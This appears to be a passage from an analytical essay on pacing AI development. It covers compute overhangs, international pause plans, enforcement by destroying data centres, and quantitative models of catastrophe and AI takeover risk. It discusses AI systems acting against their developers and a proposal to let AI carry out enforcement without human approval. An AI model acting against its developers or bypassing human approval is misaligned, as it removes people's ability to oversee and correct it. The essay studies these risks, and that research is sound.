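Nobody has tested either relation over such a large range. Both also assume that extra compute shortens every part of the process. Suppose that 5 percent of the original year consists of delays that extra compute can't shorten, such as experiments that must follow one another. The earlier formula for waiting time then gives a speed-up of about 19 instead of 625, or about 17 instead of 100. The explosion in 2040 would take around three weeks under either relation, which is much longer than 14 hours but still very little time for governments to agree on a response.

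The harm from the extra chips depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson argues that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly be catastrophic, a faster one later can't make things much worse. But a shortage of compute for experiments might have prevented any explosion driven by methods alone. In that case, the plan would remove the shortage, and a breakdown could set off an explosion that would otherwise never have happened.

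Methods can accumulate too. Under the plan, companies publish new algorithms that nobody is allowed to use yet, so a country that broke the agreement could apply all of them almost at once. If those algorithms made compute ten times as productive, and that helped research as much as ten times the chips would, the speed-up in 2033 would rise from 25 to 125, or from 10 to 32 with the square-root relation.

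The extra compute would also be spread among more companies and countries. During the 2030s, a growing number of them would have enough to attempt an explosion in secret. Each might be tempted to go first because it feared that another would.

A breakthrough could be a problem even if nobody cheated. If governments held methods back for years while chips were built, they would be deliberately creating a hardware overhang. In a discussion of the plan, a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that an easy improvement in methods would then have a much larger effect than if methods had kept improving and chips hadn't.

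### Disabling each other's compute

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, a race could restart with ten or even 100 times as much compute as before. To guard against this, the plan would let each country disable the data centres that the other had built since the agreement began. Both countries would then fall back to roughly the compute they had at the start, and a renewed race would go no faster than the original one. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

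Davidson doubts that the threat would work when it was needed. A country would have to notice a violation and act on it before the explosion had gone too far, possibly within days. He worries more about whether the country would be willing to act. The expectation of retaliation discourages a country from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage a country from enforcing the agreement, because it would lose its own compute if it disabled its rival's.

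A lasting response would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, because the factories and robots could soon replace the lost computers. In the scenario, these factories and robots make up most of the physical economy by then. Davidson notes that Nvidia got the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

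China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also keeps a protected reserve in proportion to its share of compute before the agreement. If only the reserves survived, China would have 8 percent of the remaining compute and the United States would have 80 percent. China would then start a race with a tenth of America's compute, down from more than half.

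Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the response without waiting for human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but the systems could then destroy much of the economy in response to a false alarm before anyone had checked it.

Even a moderate chance of losing its new data centres might deter a country from cheating. But if it cheated anyway and nobody responded, all the accumulated compute would be available for the race. The plan therefore depends on how governments would behave in a crisis that has no close precedent.

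### Freezing chips instead

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which governments would stop the construction of new AI compute and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement failed, the countries would have about as much compute for a race as they had when the agreement began.

One drawback is that AI would have to improve through efficiency, perhaps including the opaque reasoning that Plan A tries to avoid. Davidson considers this serious but thinks people will eventually have to learn to make opaque systems safe, unless they ban them permanently. Under his alternative, they would start that work with help from AIs that reason in words but are less capable than the ones Plan A would provide.

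The other main drawback of freezing chips is that methods, unlike chips, leak. Suppose a secret project has 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute when the agreement begins and can't get more. If everyone else's compute grows 10,000-fold, as in Plan A, the project's share shrinks to about 0.00015 percent by 2040. If chips are frozen, its share stays at 1.5 percent, and if it then copies methods that make compute ten times as productive, it can do as much as 15 percent of the original world total could have done with the old methods.

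Davidson suggests that companies could limit this by improving their security and designing methods that run well only on the specialised hardware in licensed data centres. Davidson also suggests that governments could favour methods that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a small project.

His argument for starting with methods is mainly that it keeps options open. Nobody yet knows how reliably countries could detect cheating, or whether opaque models can be made safe. If governments freeze chips first and then find they can't trust the new methods, they can switch to adding chips, although building them would take a while. If they add chips first and then find they can't enforce the agreement, they would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories, which they would be very reluctant to do.

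This is a good reason to hesitate before building a large surplus of compute, but methods are hard to reverse as well. Governments can dismantle a data centre, even if they are reluctant to, but they can't make people forget an algorithm, and a secret project would ignore a ban on using it. Freezing chips therefore keeps more options open only if governments can stop the most dangerous methods from leaking, or if those methods need more compute than a secret project has.

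Davidson is unsure which arrangement is safer overall. He remains sympathetic to Plan A because he thinks AI progress will have to slow down at some point. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement also prefers to restrict the supply of compute and let work on methods continue, and guesses that this alone could provide 15 to 30 more years in many scenarios.

### How quickly a rival could catch up

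An agreement is easier to keep if a country that discovers cheating still has time to respond. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how this time would shrink as compute grew during a pause.

In the model, which dates from November 2026, two countries have stopped improving their AI, and one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances in two ways:

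follower's progress = own research + diffusion rate × remaining gap

The follower's own research depends on its compute and on how much its current AI helps. The follower also gains from diffusion, picking up ideas the leader has already developed, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. There is less to pick up as the gap narrows, so the follower's progress slows. It therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it was only six months behind.

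Compute doubles every six months during the pause. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the speed at which the follower could do its own research doubles every year. A secret programme can therefore advance faster the longer the pause has lasted.

| Months since the pause began | Compute compared with the start | Time for the follower to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 months |
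| 6 | 2 times | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 4 times | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 8 times | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 16 times | 5.7 months |

Research capacity quadruples over the two years, but the catch-up time only about halves. Diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, and in the model, extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

The time is shorter when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months two years later. If the countries are equal, a secret programme takes the lead at once. What matters then is how long it needs to build a decisive lead. If that lead equals the progress of the first 12 months of a full-speed race, the time available is:

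time to respond = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

Here d is the number of months since the pause began. The formula gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. This is awkward for Plan A, which would bring China closer to the United States in compute and give both countries access to new methods.

Countries with less time to respond must spend more on monitoring. Gan calculates that the rate of detection needed to deter cheating doubles when the time to respond halves. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to deter it. But the countries will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from cooperating, which in this example is the first 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it for 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, they wouldn't agree to a pause at all.

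These dates depend heavily on assumptions. The six-month lag and the initial catch-up time of 12 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to match them. The 12 months is therefore an input, and the 8.6 and 5.7 months are results. Gan also assumed the growth rate of compute and the square-root relation. The values that the two countries place on control and cooperation, and the cost of monitoring, are illustrative.

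In the model, it is also a serious loss if the follower overtakes the leader during the pause. In the main example, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, because its research is much faster once it restarts. A follower would gain from cheating only if it could use a temporary lead, for example to put military pressure on its rival.

Compute would grow much more slowly during Plan A's pause than Gan assumes. The pause runs from 2035 to 2040, when compute grows by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year in Davidson's calculation. At that rate it doubles every 18 months instead of every six, and takes six years to grow 16-fold. If the catch-up time started at 12 months, it would therefore take longer than the whole pause to fall to 5.7 months. It might start lower, since the two countries would be more alike by then.

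AI doesn't advance during Gan's pause, so the whole decline in catch-up time comes from growth in compute. If the number of chips were also frozen, the time to respond would stay the same. This supports Davidson's concern about accumulating chips, but it doesn't fully support his alternative, because better methods would also make a secret programme faster.

### Restricting both inputs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that would restrict both compute and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors would monitor all clusters of AI chips except small ones. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems.

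A limit on training runs alone would not stop progress in methods, since many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed little compute. The ban on research is meant to prevent this progress, so that fewer unused methods would be available if the agreement ended.

The draft agreement controls where chips go and what their owners do with them. Unless governments also limited chip production, compute could still build up in monitored data centres. Even without new chips, the owner of a cluster like the one that trained Grok 4 could exceed the training limit 500-fold as soon as the agreement collapsed, though this would only return AI training to its earlier scale.

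Compared with Plan A, the draft gives up more capable AI's help with safety research, and it requires governments to police ideas. Commenters on the AI Futures Project announcement disagreed about whether that is wise. One feared that researchers with little compute would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres could not contain such an algorithm, so the commenter wanted legal limits on spreading AI research, like those on nuclear weapons designs.

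Kokotajlo replied that such limits would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though he was open to stricter rules if they gained enough political support. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and the agreement would hold only if both were convinced it was too dangerous to run. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very bad, and valued the limits mainly for delaying the discovery.

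### Moving compute to other uses

Companies could also slow the search for methods without freezing chips or banning research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit the share of their compute that goes to making AI more capable. The rest would serve customers or support safety research. Independent auditors would check how each company used its chips.

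The companies would record every job on their chips, including who ran it and how long it took. They would then classify each job, and any job that improved AI's abilities would count towards the limit, even if it also improved safety. Work for customers would count too if the company later used the results for training. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases would be hard to classify.

They estimate roughly that limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar result. In their example of a company without a limit, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research. Cutting this share to 15 percent reduces it by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its capability research has as much compute as before after about a year, and stays about a year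 behind where it would have been. This calculation leaves out the growing contribution of AI itself to research.

The limit would create a small surplus. If the rules ended, a company could move its chips back to capability research within days or weeks, giving that research 4.3 times as much compute. Research would then go 2.1 times as fast if its speed rises with the square root of compute, or 2.8 times as fast if it rises fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute. Both factors are far below those for a breakdown of Plan A, mainly because the limit is a share of compute that the company would have bought anyway.

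Larsen and Dean don't expect a one-year delay to be enough. They want governments to use the year to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement, such as Plan A or MIRI's proposal. The audits would be useful under either one, since inspectors would already have practice checking what companies do with their chips.

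## Whether earlier or later arrival is safer

Plan A, a freeze on chips and a limit on capability research would all make the most powerful AI arrive later. An older argument implies that this could be a mistake:

1. The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the more unused computing power there will be when it does.
2. With more unused computing power, AI will improve faster after it arrives.
3. Faster improvement is more dangerous, because people have less time to make AI safe and adapt to it.
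4. It is therefore safer for human-level AI to arrive early.

A late and gradual arrival of AI would presumably be better still, since people would have more time beforehand and just as much time during takeoff. The argument for earlier arrival matters only if waiting now makes the takeoff shorter.

### From brain emulation to OpenAI's 2023 statement

Shulman and Sandberg claimed that a late arrival would be sudden, and drew some policy lessons from this. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that a sudden breakthrough would find most societies unprepared and reward whoever compromised on safety to be first. One remedy was to find the missing methods sooner, though he thought that if this were easy, someone would already have done it. Another was to work harder on brain scanning and neuroscience, so that brain emulation might arrive while hardware was still the bottleneck.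 But neuroscience could stall too, and then surplus hardware would build up anyway.

Sandberg also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, and asked who would want to do that. Slower hardware progress would reduce the surplus without making AI arrive sooner, so people who worry about overhangs don't have to favor developing AI faster.

OpenAI used the argument to support developing AI sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a gradual transition would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass laws. AI could arrive early or late, with a slow or fast takeoff, and he wrote that many at the company thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of these four combinations. They expected early arrival to make coordination easier, and to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute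 overhang".

In the same statement, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of their training compute. Such a limit could create an overhang if chip production continued, so even in 2023 OpenAI didn't treat avoiding an overhang as an overriding goal.

By 2026 the debate had moved towards slowing AI development. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slower progress could give safety researchers an extra year or two, as Gan (2026)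 notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

OpenAI's policy paper from that year, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, leaves decisions about the pace of AI to democratic processes rather than to any one company. This position is compatible with either an early or a late arrival.

### Whether the surplus grows with time

Little unused compute builds up if methods improve gradually and developers already use all they can afford, or if governments also restrict chips. In his AI Impacts essay on overhangs, Stein-Perlman calls the claim that overhangs would make slowing AI unsafe "far too strong". For example, making compute more expensive slows AI without leaving unused compute.

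Moving fast can even increase one kind of surplus, because a race to train larger models leaves more spare compute after each training run. A commenter on the essay guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 graphics processors for training but only about eight to run one copy. The training hardware could therefore run about 1,250 copies. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train and three times as much to run. If training takes equally long, the hardware for the larger model could run about 3,750 copies.

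Altman's later plan to expand the supply of AI chips on an enormous scale, reported by Daniel (2024) in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, drew a different objection. Lovely argues in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that, by Altman's own reasoning of a year earlier, more compute makes the transition to AGI more dangerous. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. It treats the overhang argument as an excuse for racing and says that Altman's rush to build hardware showed the excuse to be hollow.

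Altman's motives don't settle whether the argument is right. OpenAI could reply that it uses the chips it buys, so they aren't an overhang. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar describes a cycle in which better hardware and models lead to better products, which create more demand. The first chip OpenAI designed, Jalapeño, is for running models. But once its models were good enough, a company could switch such chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, so chips already in use can still speed up a takeoff.

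Whether more chips make a takeoff faster depends on how much sooner they make AI arrive. Suppose the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and extra investment doubles the amount available at every date. That doubling equals about nine months of growth. If compute is the only bottleneck, human-level AI arrives nine months earlier, with the same amount of compute as it would have had otherwise. If the bottleneck is a method that more compute doesn't help to find, AI arrives no earlier and has twice as much compute. Building more chips is therefore most dangerous when methods are the last requirement to be met, which is the case that the argument for early arrival addresses.

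### Whether an early takeoff would be slow

Even if early arrival avoids a surplus, takeoff could still be fast. If Anyone Builds It argues that intelligence probably has thresholds, beyond which a small gain in ability has very large effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but quick by evolutionary standards. Industrial civilisation then developed even faster, and other animals had no chance to adapt. The comparison shows that gradual progress can still be too fast to be safe, but it doesn't show where such a threshold lies for AI. OpenAI also expected the final stages of the transition to be quick, even if it started slowly.

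The two sides also disagree about what makes safety research productive. OpenAI's 2023 statement says that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to build them soon and study them. The book's supplement replies that developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail, and that nobody is close to knowing how to make them reliably care about what their designers want. Building stronger systems sooner wouldn't supply that knowledge. If the research must be done in sequence, it needs calendar time, and an early arrival leaves less of it.

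### Gan's model of the danger

Gan, whose model of a rival's catch-up time appeared in the discussion of Plan A, also models how delay affects the risk of losing control of AI. In his model, takeoff starts with AI that automates coding and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

A capable system is dangerous for as long as people run it, because it has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance adds danger too, since nobody knows yet how the stronger system will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger:

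hazard per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

- h is the monthly hazard of having the current system.
- k is the hazard of each unit of capability gained.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

If H is the sum of the monthly hazards, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent.

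At full speed, a developer spends half of its compute on making AI more capable and 5 percent on safety research. Takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. AI covers the second half of its range of capability in the last three months, and Gan assigns three quarters of H to those months. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 29 percent in the first 15 months and, if the world survives them, 65 percent in the last three.

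Delay gives safety knowledge time to grow but prolongs exposure to the current system. Near the beginning this exposure adds little risk, because the hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month. By the end the hazard is so high that one month at that level would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

When two countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. If both pause and continue their safety research, it falls to 27 percent with a 12-month pause and 7 percent with a 24-month pause. These figures depend on the danger ending everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the danger continues until the other country also completes its takeoff, a 24-month pause helps much less, lowering the probability from 99 percent to 79 percent.

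Gan chose the inputs behind these numbers to illustrate the model. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the full-speed figure is 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in a race between two countries falls from 80 percent to 28 percent.

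Gan also partly assumes the benefit of a pause. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk falls from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be, so the model can't show that a pause would work. It is more useful for finding which assumptions would make a pause harmful.

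### What would make a pause harmful

In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, which creates an overhang. If a developer pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual division of compute, Gan's equations imply that takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18, and that AI covers the second half of its range in about two months instead of three. The pause therefore adds 12 months before takeoff but shortens takeoff by almost seven. Considering time alone, it is a net loss if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.8 months before it.

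In Gan's main example, the shorter takeoff does not in itself increase the risk. The hazard from advancing at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress, so a given advance carries the same total danger whether it takes a day or a year. Faster progress slightly lowers the overall risk because people spend less time with each dangerous system. As a result, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing.

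People who worry about overhangs would reject that assumption, since they think a fast advance is more dangerous than a slow one of the same size. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly after a pause could add risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

Suppose that the hazard of advancing rises with the square of speed. Late in takeoff, progress after the pause is about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been, so each advance is about 1.4 times as dangerous. But a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazards to about 36 percent of their former level. Together, these effects leave about half the original danger (1.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.5), so the pause still helps. If safety research achieves nothing, however, the pause probably raises the risk. The ranking therefore depends on both how useful a year of safety research is and how dangerous speed is.

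A pause can also come too late. At the usual rate of safety research, another month of delay does more harm than good after about month 16 of the 18, because the existing system is already so dangerous. Slowing down without pausing can also be harmful. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer.

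The developer doesn't have to use the surplus to go faster. After a year of growth, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it does this after a 12-month pause in which it moved its capability compute to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.

Competition makes such restraint difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three racing companies with the same companies under a common rule that serves their joint interest. When they race, they complete takeoff in 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability is 4 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

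In the same model, adding companies strengthens each one's incentive to race. OpenAI's other reason for preferring early arrival is that coordination would be easier, and the model gives this some support if the number of leading companies would otherwise grow. But early arrival helps only if the companies then agree to slow down. The accord that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

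### Two years of progress, steady or all at once

Stein-Perlman asks how much better it would be for two years' worth of AI progress to be spread over two years than to come all at once at the end. AI reaches the same level on the same date in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of a jump.

With steady progress, researchers can test each new model and apply what they learn to the next. If a method for detecting deception worked on one model and failed on its successor, they would have time to find out why. Businesses and schools would deal with weaker systems before stronger ones, and lawmakers could respond to real accidents while the stakes were lower. But people would be exposed to increasingly dangerous systems throughout the two years.

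During a standstill, researchers could study the old models much more deeply. Governments could train inspectors, improve security at AI companies and negotiate. The Institute for Progress recommends, for example, that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and much of that work doesn't need better AI. But when the jump came, nobody would have tested the safety methods on anything between the old models and the new ones.

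Public release of AI models matters less to safety researchers than to everyone else. AI Impacts points out that companies could share unreleased models with researchers, whereas society mostly adapts to AI by using it. Alarming demonstrations could also prepare the public to some extent.

Gan's rate of learning allows a rough comparison between steady progress and a jump, if we assume that all the danger comes from advances, that it is spread evenly over the range of capability, and that a jump is no more dangerous than the same progress in small steps. With steady progress, safety knowledge reduces the total hazard to about 42 percent of what it would be without any. With a jump, the figure is 13 percent if two years of research on old models apply fully to the new ones, because all the knowledge is available before the first advance, and 100 percent if none of the research applies.

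The two paths are equally dangerous if about 42 percent of the knowledge from the old models carries over. If three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the range, that figure rises to about 59 percent, because the steady path has built up more protection by that half. Any extra danger from a sudden change would raise it further. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well safety research on weak models applies to strong ones, which nobody has measured in these terms.

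Stein-Perlman expects time to be more valuable near the end, when researchers have stronger models and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. Gan tests a similar idea by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and that half of any early knowledge is useless by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then just after month 9, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start. Waiting gains only three points even under these assumptions, and people might not know which month of takeoff they were in, so a developer that waited for the best moment could easily miss it.

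### When the danger would peak

A forecast of when AI will arrive is little help in predicting when the danger will peak unless the forecaster also says what is limiting AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if there were no agreement to delay it. The group expects AI research to speed up sharply once AI can automate coding. Gan reports that the group's median forecasts for the time between automated coding and AI that surpasses top experts range from 9 to 18 months. On this view, the greatest danger could fall within a few months around the end of the decade.

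The same forecasts allow for a much slower takeoff, with 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. But a long takeoff can end quickly. In Gan's model, when takeoff lasts 36 months, AI covers the second half of its range in about four months, because both compute and AI's contribution to research keep growing. A forecaster who expects experiments to slow research at every stage should expect the danger to spread over a longer period.

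Other forecasts are much later. In the more recent of the two surveys of AI researchers that RAND's report cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Such a late arrival could be sudden or gradual. If AI lacks a necessary method while chips keep improving, the danger could peak abruptly after two decades in which AI seemed to fall short. If chips stop improving, or methods improve slowly but steadily, there may be no large surplus of computing power to cause a jump.

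Evidence about automated research should help narrow this down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think the effect of automation on the growth of AI's abilities is less clear. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. That suggests a shortage of labour had been preventing some experiments, though growth in OpenAI's compute would also have allowed more of them.

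People still did most of the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed human help at least once. If that share falls quickly and results improve along with the number of experiments, the AI Futures Project's dates will look more plausible. If OpenAI runs many more experiments without progressing faster, something other than research labour is probably limiting progress, and the most dangerous period may be further away.
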